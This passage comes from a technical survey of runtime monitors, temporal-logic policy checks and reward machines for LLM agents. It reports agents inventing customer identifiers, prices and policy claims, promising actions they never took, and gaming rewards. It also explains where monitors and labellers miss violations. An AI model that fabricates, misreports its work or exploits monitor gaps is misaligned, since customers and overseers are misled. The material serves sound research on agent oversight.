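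Xiao and colleagues encoded only the 37 rules they could decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that need facts from the company's database. For example, one of the airline's excluded rules lets a customer with a basic-economy ticket and no insurance cancel for a full refund only within 24 hours of booking. A log might show a correct identity check followed by a cancellation, but whether the cancellation was allowed depends on the booking time and ticket type. AGENT-C handles such checks by querying the tools' state before a call.

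Other parts of a policy concern what the agent tells the customer. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which also enforces a formal policy on τ²-bench, deals with this by reporting two counts of violations. The first is the number of calls that the formal policy denies, which a replay can determine exactly. The second is the number of runs in which a judge model finds a breach of the full written policy. This count covers more rules but is subject to the judge's mistakes.

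Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, suggest that the uncovered part is large. They used GPT-5 to judge τ-bench runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, and found violations in 27% to 78% of the successful runs. These included invented prices and false statements about the company's policy, made in ordinary messages. False statements about policy made up 47.8% of Kimi's airline violations. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would do something and then never made the tool call. A response formula could describe this failure only with a proposition for "the agent promised to do this", which a tool-call log doesn't contain. The judge was fairly reliable, since Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% for each model.

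ContrAgent runs into the same limit on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. With contracts based on the benchmark's list of risk types, ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. It missed about 39 of the 301 unsafe records, which Xiao and colleagues describe as semantic. In these, the harm lay in the meaning of what the agent did, while the sequence of tool calls looked acceptable. For instance, an agent with permission to post messages could post a defamatory one and still make the right calls in the right order.

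### The verifier tax

SOPBench suggests that a monitor can block an agent's bad calls while barely lowering its success rate. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) is much more pessimistic. Its abstract reports that enforcement intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but that in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. Each model worked in three set-ups:

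- In the baseline, the model called tools directly.
- In Triad, the same model took turns as planner, actor and verifier. If the verifier rejected an action, the actor could revise it. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through anyway.
- Triad-Safety worked in the same way, but the verifier's prompt also contained the company's rules.

Running everything three times gave 2,970 runs. The table compares the baseline with Triad-Safety. "Safe success" means the agent finished the task correctly without a violation.

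| Model and domain | Baseline: success (%) | Baseline: safe success (%) | Triad-Safety: success (%) | Triad-Safety: safe success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Blocking can't have caused the low rate of safe success, because the rate was as low or lower without blocking. These agents already failed most tasks without it, and nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes involved a violation. The 94% figure is a single result from GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks.

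Most of those violations were made-up identifiers, which appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details and asked for another way to verify. The agent looked up "John Doe" with zip code 12345, passed the identity check, and finished the task with full marks. This baseline run had no verifier, but Triad-Safety's verifier probably wouldn't have stopped the lookup either. Its prompt told it to approve any tool that searches for a user ID, which is reasonable because an agent has to search before it can identify anyone. The 94% is therefore unlikely to include these lookups.

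Sah and colleagues propose a remedy that amounts to trace grounding. Before a call goes ahead, a program would check that every identifier in it appeared earlier in the session. For a customer lookup, the identifier would have to appear in the customer's own messages, so "John Doe" would fail because the customer never gave that name. This is a rule about the past, much like AGENT-C's identity rule, and checking it needs no judgment from a model unless the customer phrases the information unusually.

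Several differences explain why SOPBench looks so much better. Gemini 2.5 Flash could already complete 91% of the permitted tasks, so there were many successes to preserve. ContrAgent's contracts came from the same procedures as the grading, whereas Sah and colleagues' audit counted fabricated identifiers that their verifier was instructed to allow. Stopping a forbidden task also counts as a good result on SOPBench, while safe success requires the agent to finish the task. The benchmark alone doesn't account for the gap, since AGENT-C more than doubled Qwen3-32B's compliant completions on τ-bench's retail tasks.

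Sah and colleagues also report that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, but much of this seems to reflect how weak the agents were. Runs with a rejection and no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. The evidence for added computation is stronger, since planning and verification together multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. A deterministic monitor avoids nearly all of this increase, and ContrAgent's check took about a tenth of a millisecond per call on SOPBench.

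In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential single-study finding in their collection, but they rate the certainty of the evidence for it "Very Low", the lowest of four ratings. The evidence comes from one study in a narrow simulated domain, with no replication and no confidence interval for the main figures. They also list the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate), which the original results don't show. Safe success under Triad-Safety was equal to the baseline in one setting and slightly higher in the other three. The survey gives the same rating to six of its other eight principal claims, including the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains.

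## Finding violations in long text logs

ContrAgent gets its labels from exact tests on tool names, arguments and text patterns. These tests work badly on the many logs that describe events in ordinary language. One option is to give a language model the whole log and the rules, and ask it to find the violations. TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a system by Alamdari and colleagues, uses a language model only to label each step. It then reaches a verdict using LTL progression, which rewrites each rule into what the rest of the trace must satisfy.

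### How TRAC reaches a verdict

Suppose an agent writes, "I've sent the $40 back to your card." The labelling model receives that text with a list of propositions and labels *refund* as true. TRAC then updates each formula and reports the rule as violated, satisfied or undecided. Whenever a formula changes, TRAC saves the step's number, text and labels in a record called a witness. In a run of 800 steps, the witness for a refund without approval might contain a single step, so an auditor can check the verdict without reading the other 799.

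The soundness theorem guarantees TRAC's "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts only when the labelling function assigns every relevant proposition that holds and no proposition that doesn't hold.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that TRAC will give a verdict as soon as one is certain. Suppose an operator requires the agent both to delete a backup eventually and never to delete it. No trace can satisfy the resulting formula, F delete ∧ G ¬delete, but progression leaves it unchanged after every step without a deletion, so TRAC keeps reporting "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier work that found such cases to be rare in real specifications.

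### Small labellers against large judges

To compare TRAC with judges, Alamdari and colleagues had several language models act as agents in three text environments, then audited the logs:

- In IPC-Trucks, a delivery-planning problem, the agent had 20 packages to deliver under 27 rules, such as "package 2 before package 1".
- In TextWorld, a cooking game, there were four rules. One required the agent to examine each item right after taking it.
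- In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, there were five rules. One required the agent to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

The score was F1, computed over 40 runs. F1 combines precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that the auditor finds). TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even with a small labelling model, it scored higher than the largest models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

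The labelling itself was less uniform. The appendix gives these accuracies for single propositions:

| Labelling model | IPC-Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

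In IPC-Trucks every model mislabelled more than a fifth of the propositions, and bigger models did no better. One likely reason is that some rules depend on facts that a single action doesn't reveal, such as which areas of the truck are empty. These error rates are averages over all propositions, so they don't show how often an error changed a verdict.

Alamdari and colleagues also told the judges which propositions were true at every step and instructed them to trust this information. This didn't reliably raise F1, so the judges mainly struggled to work out whether a sequence of known facts broke a rule. Results were similar on *AgentJudgeBench*, a set of 3,808 tool-calling tasks for testing judges. Judges did worse on harder workflows, and showing them the ground truth had mixed effects.

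The comparison favours TRAC in two ways. The labeller handles one step at a time, whereas the judge must check every action against every rule in a single answer. The ground truth is also TRAC's own output with perfect labels, so a judge loses marks whenever it reads an English rule differently from the formula. The researchers reduced the second problem by wording some rules very precisely. For example, the TextWorld rules specify the step at which an unused knife becomes a violation.

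### Where models lose track of order

A second set of experiments removed the labelling problem. The traces consisted of random sentences such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and the model only had to say whether a trace satisfied a rule. Because the events were random, the model couldn't rely on knowing, for example, that a payment usually follows an invoice. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

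The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), which means A happens and B happens at a later step. The complex rule accepted any of 16 ordered sequences of events, arranged as a branching tree.

| What increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 and dropped almost to chance. Frontier models stayed accurate. | Frontier models declined with the gap, and smaller models fell to chance. |
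| Rules judged at once, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models declined markedly. | Frontier models declined too. |
| Objects described in each step | Smaller models declined. Frontier models stayed accurate. | Frontier models declined too. |

The seven models the paper lists for its experiments (the six in the accuracy table and GPT-4o mini) all date from 2024 or 2025. Today's models probably stay accurate over longer gaps and with more complex rules, but the order in which the problems appeared is still informative. A frontier model could follow one simple rule across 1,000 steps but lost accuracy when the rule had many branches.

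Some of the causes of error are hard to separate. The traces got longer as the gap between events grew, so a model may have done worse because of the extra text rather than the distance. In the test with several complex rules, the average gap changed along with the number of rules, from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five and 40 with twenty.

Alamdari and colleagues tested seven rule patterns, wording each in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula attached. None of the three wordings reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns.

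In all these tests, the model read the trace unaided. A model that can run code could write a short program to check the order of events. Alamdari and colleagues list code-based monitors written by language models as future work. Such a monitor would be much like TRAC's, in that a program would handle the order of events.

### Predicting a violation three steps ahead

TRAC can also run alongside an agent and try to prevent violations. Before each step, the predictive version has the agent's model write several possible continuations. It labels them, progresses each rule through them, and takes the share that end in a violation as the estimated risk. In the experiments it looked three steps ahead. If the risk passed a threshold, Alamdari and colleagues tried one of three interventions:

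- **Resampling:** the model generates five outputs, and TRAC picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Reminding:** TRAC adds the remaining formula to the prompt in English and tells the agent to comply with it.
- **Switching:** a second copy of the same model chooses the action. Its prompt contains the rules but not the task.

In every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate with no significant loss in task reward. But an operator has to choose an intervention before knowing which one works, so this result is weaker than it may sound. The researchers also avoided models so capable that violations would be rare, so the benefit may be smaller for stronger agents.

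Prediction is most useful for duties the agent must fulfill soon. If an agent has to examine an item immediately after taking it, a forecast can prompt a reminder in time. The rule "no refund before approval" doesn't need a forecast, because checking the proposed refund is enough. A three-step forecast doesn't help with the confirmation rule in the middle of a long session, because that rule can't be violated until the session ends.

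Sampling also misses unlikely events. If 5% of continuations contain a violation, ten independent samples will contain none about 60% of the time. The sampled continuations don't include new tool results or customer messages either, so the forecast can't account for violations that a surprising reply would cause.

### How labelling errors add up

Consider the rule "never issue a refund above $500", written G ¬large_refund, and an agent that obeys it throughout. If the labeller wrongly reports a large refund even once, the monitor declares a permanent violation. With a false-alarm rate of p per step and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

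1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |

A labeller that is right on 99.9% of clean steps would therefore flag most compliant runs of 1,000 steps. To flag no more than 5% of those runs, it could make only about one false alarm in 19,500 steps.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 such runs contain a real violation and the monitor catches them all. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, it would also flag about 600 of the 950 compliant runs, so only about 8% of the flagged runs would contain a real violation.

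Real errors are rarely independent. A labeller that confuses store credit with a refund will make the same mistake each time store credit comes up. The average is still one false alarm per 1,000 steps, but the false alarms cluster in fewer runs, so the monitor flags fewer compliant runs than the table suggests.

By contrast, the chance of missing a single violation does not depend on the length of the run. If the labeller overlooks 10% of large refunds, a run with one large refund escapes detection 10% of the time, whether it has ten steps or a thousand.

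For "eventually send the report", a false label has the opposite effect, because a single false *report_sent* satisfies the rule for good. With a 0.1% chance of this error at each step, the monitor would pass 63% of the 1,000-step runs in which the agent never sent the report. Similarly, under the approval rule, one false approval label makes the monitor accept every later refund.

The 98% or 99% accuracies in ScienceWorld can't be used directly in this table, because they combine false alarms and misses over many propositions. But if even a tenth of the errors at 99% accuracy are false alarms on one forbidden event, the false alarm rate for that event is 0.1%, which gives the 63% in the table.

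### Living with imperfect labels

To handle noisy labels, Alamdari and colleagues use a monitor that restores the original formula after each violation and continues checking, so the operator gets a count instead of one permanent verdict. If false alarms occur at a rate of 0.1% per step, a compliant run of 1,000 steps has about a 0.4% chance of five or more. An operator who investigates only runs with at least five alarms would therefore see few compliant ones. This works for a rule against rude replies, which an agent might break many times, but not for "never delete the backup", because one real deletion would fall below the five-alarm threshold.

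Resetting can also change what a rule means, because the published algorithm resets after satisfaction as well as after violation. On the log *approve*, *refund*, the approval satisfies (¬refund) W approve, so the monitor restores the formula and then counts the refund as a violation. Replacing *approve* with a proposition that stays true at later steps, such as "an approval is on record", fixes this.

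Better labels address the cause of the problem, and one way to get them is to require two labellers to agree. If each raises a false alarm on 0.1% of steps and their errors are independent, both do so on one step in a million, and the monitor flags about 0.1% of compliant 1,000-step runs. But two language models often misread the same ambiguous sentence, so their errors are not fully independent. Requiring agreement also increases misses, from 10% to 19% if each model independently overlooks 10% of violations.

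A person can do the second check when the monitor only audits finished runs. The witness identifies the suspicious step, so a 0.1% false alarm rate would add about one manual check per 1,000 steps. When the monitor blocks actions, false alarms at the same rate interrupt the agent about once per 1,000 steps.

A monitor can use graded verdicts to report uncertainty. *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle, 2026) replaces true and false labels with three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r observations supporting a proposition and s against it, the numbers are r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2) under the paper's usual setting for two-valued questions. The operator chooses how much disbelief counts as a violation.

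For the proposition "this step complied", one adverse check gives a disbelief of 1/3 and an uncertainty of 2/3. Three adverse checks with none in favour give a disbelief of 3/5, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.6 would declare a violation only after the third. The repeated checks have to concern the same step. Herd and colleagues mainly have in mind lasting conditions, such as an obstacle in the road, for which evidence can build up over time. If a monitor pooled evidence across a whole run, one forbidden refund among 500 clean steps would give a disbelief of only 1/503.

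*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) also accumulates evidence, but without formulas. Its monitors learn what healthy runs look like and raise an alarm when small deviations add up. With false alarms limited to 5%, they caught 71% of failures. Accumulating evidence works better for detecting an agent that is gradually drifting or stuck in a loop than for detecting a single forbidden act.

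*AgentLTL* scores the run instead of the labels. The score is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. If 20 rules have equal weight, one falsely reported violation lowers the score from 1 to 0.95. A real violation of one rule lowers it by the same amount, so the weights have to reflect how serious each rule is.

Thresholds also depend on the scoring model. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, had models score the severity of failures in 2,904 coding-agent runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give harsher scores than Claude Sonnet and Opus. If a company changes its scoring model but keeps the old threshold, its monitor may raise many more or many fewer alarms.

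### Warm greetings and refund calls

The harness records every tool call, so if the log is complete, a simple program can label the proposition "the agent called the refund tool" exactly, without a language model. Such a program can check 1,000 steps without raising a false alarm. Code that inspects the software has an advantage over a language model even for more complicated facts. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two automatic graders with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. Hard-coded checks agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and a language model working from screenshots and the agent's log agreed on 95.

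Even with exact labels, a checker can miss faults if its rules are incomplete. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a checker with eight exact rules on 400 agent runs. The checker raised no false alarms on clean runs but caught only two-thirds of the faults. It missed every case in which the agent looked up an order instead of the company's policy, because no rule required the policy lookup. A rule added afterwards caught all 50 of those faults, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original checker had passed. The new rule may have required a stricter sequence of steps than the task needed.

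"The agent greeted the customer warmly" is harder to judge because people can disagree about it even when they have the full text. In *ProMemAgent* (2026), a paper on assistants that offer help unprompted, two people judged the assistant's performance and agreed 93.9% of the time. GPT-5-mini agreed with them 95.7% and 94.8% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. A better model can't remove disagreement between people. The soundness theorem assumes that each label is either correct or incorrect, but for some greetings there may be no settled answer.

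This matters more when the monitor needs more judgments. Suppose two people disagreed about warmth 6.1% of the time. A rule about the opening greeting would require one judgment per session, while a rule that every reply must be warm would require 50 in a session of 50 replies. If disagreements were independent, the two people would differ on at least one reply in about 96% of these longer sessions.

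One of Alamdari and colleagues' examples combines both kinds of proposition. The agent must greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before continuing the conversation. A pattern match can check the number exactly. The company could define a warm greeting as one that includes the customer's name and the word "welcome", which is just as easy to check, but a curt message could contain both.

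## Training an agent with a reward machine

The labels a monitor uses can also be used to train the agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Labels matter even more in training than in monitoring because the agent changes in response to them. If a company rewarded greetings that contain the customer's name and the word "welcome", it would get more greetings with those words, but they might not be any warmer.

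Standard algorithms assume that rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current situation and the agent's action in it. Rules about order break this assumption. For example, whether an agent should be rewarded for issuing a refund depends on whether an approval came earlier, perhaps hundreds of steps ago. A reward machine handles such rules by keeping a small record of what has happened so far.

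### Fetching and delivering coffee

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine by five components:

- U, a finite set of states
- u₀, the state in which the machine starts
- F, a set of terminal states, which end the task
- δᵤ, a function that takes the current state and the propositions true at this step, and returns the next state
- δᵣ, a function that takes the same two inputs and returns a reward

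In the running example, a robot on a grid must fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without breaking a decoration by stepping on it. The machine needs two ordinary states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "has coffee".

| Machine state | Labels at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | *coffee*, no *decoration* | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | *decoration* | end | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
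| u₁ | *office*, no *decoration* | end | 1 |
| u₁ | *decoration* | end | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the robot passes through the office, picks up coffee and returns, so the log is {*office*}, {}, {*coffee*}, {}, {*office*}. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The first and last steps have the same labels but different rewards because the machine is in u₀ at the first step and u₁ at the last.

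Developers don't have to design the machine by hand. Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, describe a conversion that starts from a formula. A program turns the formula into an automaton, as it would for a monitor, and attaches a reward of 1 to the transitions that satisfy the formula and 0 to all others. This works for LTLf, and for safety and cosafety formulas in ordinary LTL. Writing c, o and d for the three propositions, the coffee task is

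(¬d) U (c ∧ ¬d ∧ X((¬d) U (o ∧ ¬d)))

### The machine's state as memory

A robot that observes only its position can't learn the coffee task properly, because moving into the office sometimes earns 1 and sometimes nothing. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore give it the pair (s, u), where s is its position and u is the machine's state. The next position depends only on the current position and action, and the next machine state depends only on u and the labels of that move. The reward is now Markovian with respect to the pairs, so any standard algorithm can learn from it. On a grid of 100 squares, the robot has to learn about 200 pairs instead of 100 positions.

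*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) tested the effect of hiding the monitor's state from an agent that had to visit letters on a grid in a fixed order. An agent that could see the state learned to succeed consistently within 1,000 attempts, even without extra rewards for partial progress. An earlier system that hid the state didn't learn the task reliably.

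The argument holds only if each label depends on a single move. Alamdari and colleagues' labelling function can use the whole history, and if it does, the pair (s, u) may not include everything the next label depends on.

Knowing the reward machine also lets the agent learn more from each step. If the robot reaches the office without coffee, the actual reward is 0, but a program can compute that the same move would have earned 1 in state u₁. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learning algorithm one such experience for every machine state. The robot therefore learns the way to the office before it has ever carried coffee there.

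Language agents gain less from this trick. A language agent's situation is its transcript, which already determines the machine's state, so a transcript without an approval never occurs with a state that records one. Showing the agent the machine's state may still help in a long task, because an earlier approval may no longer be in the model's context window.

### Where the reward and the rule diverge

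A reward machine built from a formula doesn't always favour the behaviour most likely to satisfy that formula. Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, which favours speed. Suppose rewards lose 1% of their value with each step. A safe route that always succeeds after 60 steps is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. A risky route that takes 20 steps and succeeds 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.65, so the agent learns to take the risky route. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that actions have no random effects.

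*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. A robot patrols four rooms, and a loose electrical wire blocks the shortest route. The robot can take a long detour on every round, or it can try to fix the wire, with a one-in-five chance of permanently ending its patrols. If each completed round earns a reward, trying to fix the wire can have the higher expected value.

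Rewards for repeated events cause a different problem. If a company gave its agent 1 point for every refund it confirmed, the agent could earn more points by issuing refunds nobody had asked for, without breaking the confirmation rule. Hahn and colleagues cite a known case from a boat-racing game, where the designers rewarded the agent for hitting targets and assumed it would also finish the race.

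Toro Icarte and colleagues offer a safer way to reward partial progress. They assign each machine state a number Φ, called its potential, and add γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward when the machine moves from u to u′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel except for the terms from the first and last states. The agent therefore gains nothing extra by going round a loop, and the best policy stays the same.

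Random variation in the size of the reward can do less damage than a wrong label. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) proves that two machines with the same average rewards lead to the same best policy. In one of its examples, a miner sells gold and platinum at fluctuating prices. But after one false approval label, the machine would reward a refund that nobody approved.

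### What each formalism can express

Reward machines can express some rules that LTLf cannot. Suppose an agent must save its work at every odd-numbered step and may also save at even-numbered steps. A reward machine needs one state for odd steps, one for even steps and a terminal state for failure. The obvious formula, save ∧ G(save → X X save), is too strict even with a weak "next" to handle the end of the trace, because an optional save at step 2 would require another at step 4.

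Wolper proved in 1983 that no LTL formula can express "p holds at every second step". A formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on any two logs that differ only in how many times their first step repeats, provided it repeats more than n times in both. For example, let p mean that a save occurs. One log has k saves and then a step without a save, and another has k + 1 saves before that step. The missing save falls on an odd step in one log, which breaks the rule, and on an even step in the other, which doesn't. If k is greater than n, the formula has the same truth value on both logs, so it can't express the rule.

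LTLf covers the star-free languages, which regular expressions can describe without the repetition operator if "not" is allowed. Reward machines cover all regular languages. They can also give different rewards for different outcomes, while a formula can only be true or false. For example, Corazza and colleagues' simplest mining machine gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't count without a limit. For example, an agent might have to return as many software licences as it borrowed. A machine with k states must reach the same state after two different numbers of loans between 0 and k. From there, the same returns get the same reward in both cases, even though they can match the loans in only one. If the agent can hold at most 100 licences, a machine with about 100 states is enough, but writing it by hand would be tedious.

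Donnelly and colleagues remove the limit by using the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), whose specifications can store values. Each loan would raise a stored number by one, each return would lower it by one, and the task would be complete when the number reached zero. They trained an agent to read a number N and later visit a letter N times. The agent succeeded for every N from 1 to 10. A competing type of machine, which they had set up for numbers up to 3, failed above 3.

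If the extra memory stores a number without an upper limit, the monitor has infinitely many states, and simple learning algorithms are no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. Donnelly and colleagues stopped at 10 to keep the number of states finite. ContrAgent's external counters offer a simpler solution, since the automaton would then need only one proposition, *balanced*.

Temporal logic and reward machines also differ on endless tasks. Over infinite traces, the formula G F check requires an agent to keep checking a queue forever. A reward machine can also run forever and reward each check, but if rewards are discounted by 1% per step, the rewards available after step 1,000 make up only about 0.004% of the maximum total. An agent that stops checking at that point loses almost no reward, yet it violates the formula.

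*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive than LTL because of this limitation, but reward machines can also express rules that LTL cannot, such as the every-second-step rule. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce, and proves that reward machines and LTL can each express a task that the other cannot.

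Hahn and colleagues combine the two. Their omega-regular reward machine marks some transitions as accepting, and the agent's first priority is to maximise the probability of taking them infinitely often. Discounted reward only decides between policies with the same probability of doing so. With these priorities, the robot in the patrol example avoids the wire.

| Formalism | A requirement it can express | A requirement it can't express |
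|---|---|---|
| LTLf | No refund before approval | Save at every second step |
| Reward machine | Save at every second step | As many returns as loans, without a limit |
| RML reward machine | As many returns as loans, without a limit | (Donnelly and colleagues leave its exact limits open) |
| LTL over infinite traces | Keep checking the queue for ever | Save at every second step |
| Omega-regular reward machine | Patrol for ever, and prefer shorter rounds | As many returns as loans, without a limit |

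Most language agents work in sessions that end, so they rarely need the infinite-trace formalisms. Counting and matching data are more common needs.

### Goals without a deadline

An agent may not be able to learn an objective even if we can write it down. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a standard definition of successful learning called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After a finite number of practice steps, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps can't depend on details of the environment that the agent doesn't know.

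In their example, an agent has two buttons and the goal F h, "eventually reach h". Each press of the first button leads to h with probability p and otherwise does nothing. Each press of the second leads to a dead end, q, with the same probability. The agent doesn't know which button is which. The best policy is to keep pressing the first button, which eventually reaches h with probability 1.

The chance that N practice presses produce any effect is at most

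1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 1,000 presses and p equal to one in a million, this is about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases the agent learns nothing and must guess. A wrong guess reaches h with probability 0 instead of 1. No fixed number of presses is enough for every p, because p can always be small enough to make them uninformative.

A deadline removes the problem. If the agent has only 100 steps to reach h and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only about 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong button barely lowers the agent's chance of success. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the agent can learn which button is good with a reasonable amount of practice.

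Yang and colleagues prove that this holds generally. An LTL objective is PAC-learnable exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a trace satisfies it. "Never reach q" is therefore not PAC-learnable either, even though it is a safety property. A monitor can enforce "never delete the backup" because it recognises the deletion call, but an agent can't tell from either button whether pressing it will lead to q.

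Knowing more about the environment can restore the guarantee. If the agent knows that p is at least 1%, 299 presses give it a 95% chance of seeing an effect. Other researchers replace the LTL objective with a related reward. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) traces these schemes back to 2014 and notes that they match the original objective only as their settings approach a limit that no real system can reach.

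The impossibility result doesn't apply to a language agent with a cap on its number of steps, because every LTLf rule is settled by the time the agent reaches the cap. But the positive result is not very reassuring, because it allows the amount of practice to grow with the number of possible situations, which for a language agent are all the transcripts it could produce.

### A compliance score as a reward

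Some recent systems use language models to write reward machines. *ARM-FM* (2025) generates them with foundation models, and *RM-VLM* (2026) turns written task descriptions into machines that work from images. Language agents that learned from a reward machine are harder to find. *AgentLTL* (July 2026) comes close. It scores a finished run against a set of temporal rules and uses the score as a reward, but it has no machine state and gives no rewards during the run.

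Its tasks are small procedures built from arithmetic tools with names such as tool_a. In one, the agent gets a list of numbers, calls tool_b on each even number and tool_c on each odd one, then adds up the results with tool_d. A program runs the procedure to produce a reference trace and derives the rules from that trace. The weight is 4 for a rule about the overall sequence of calls, 3 for rules about the order of pairs of calls or the number of calls, 2 for correct branching, 1.5 for arguments taken from the prompt, and 1 for exact arguments.

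The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 300 examples from 15 procedure templates, most of which needed between three and seven calls. They used an algorithm called GRPO, which here generated 16 attempts at each task and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The reward for each attempt was

R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e⁻ᵈ

C is the compliance score. A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The distance d measures how much the agent's trace must be edited to match the reference trace. Each extra or missing call adds 1 to d, and each call to the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5. A trace with one missing call and one call with the wrong arguments has a distance of 1.5, which makes the last factor about 0.22.

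| Test set | Tasks | Correct answers, before → after (%) | Compliance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns with new numbers | 83 | 4.8 → 67.5 | 0.564 → 0.850 |
| Trained patterns, some with extra calls | 100 | 12.0 → 46.0 | 0.619 → 0.769 |
| Unseen patterns | 39 | 7.7 → 46.2 | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Trained patterns with unseen tool names | 39 | 23.1 → 61.5 | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark of longer tasks | 360 | 13.4 → 57.2 | 0.562 → 0.775 |

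On unseen patterns, training raised the number of correct answers from 3 to 18 out of 39. These tasks come from only two templates, a loop with a stopping condition and a series of branches. The training tasks contained simpler loops and branches, so the model had to recombine familiar pieces. The result with unseen tool names makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised sequences of names. On the full benchmark, training also cut the average number of calls from 50.5 to 9.1.

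One benchmark template, which puts a branch inside nested loops, stayed at 0% correct. On a simpler nested-loop template included in training, accuracy dropped from 6 of 7 correct to 1 of 7. The paper suggests that the original model had passed with short traces that skipped the loop. But the original model's compliance on this template was 0.956, and the rules covered the number and order of calls, so skipping the loop should have lowered compliance far more.

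### What the formulas contributed

Half of the reward came from the temporal rules, and the other half came from correct answers and closeness to the reference trace. During training, mean compliance with the rules rose from 0.511 to 0.770, the answer score from 0.296 to 0.728, and the closeness reward from 0.301 to 0.782. After weighting, compliance accounts for about 36% of the increase in total reward. This share doesn't show that rewarding compliance caused it to rise, because a model trained only on the answer score could also become more compliant.

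The three parts of the reward overlap heavily. The rules come from the reference trace, so a missing call both breaks a counting rule and increases the distance. Training the model again with each part left out could separate the effects, but the main results all use the combined reward. The experiment therefore shows that a reward containing temporal rules can train a small model well, but not that the rules improved on what the other two parts would achieve alone.

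The rules would have a clearer advantage in tasks without a reference trace. A customer-service agent can handle a refund properly in many ways. The rule "no refund before approval" allows all of them, whereas a distance score favours those closest to the one the developers recorded. *AgentLTL*'s benchmark doesn't test this, because its rules fix the number and order of calls almost as tightly as the reference does.

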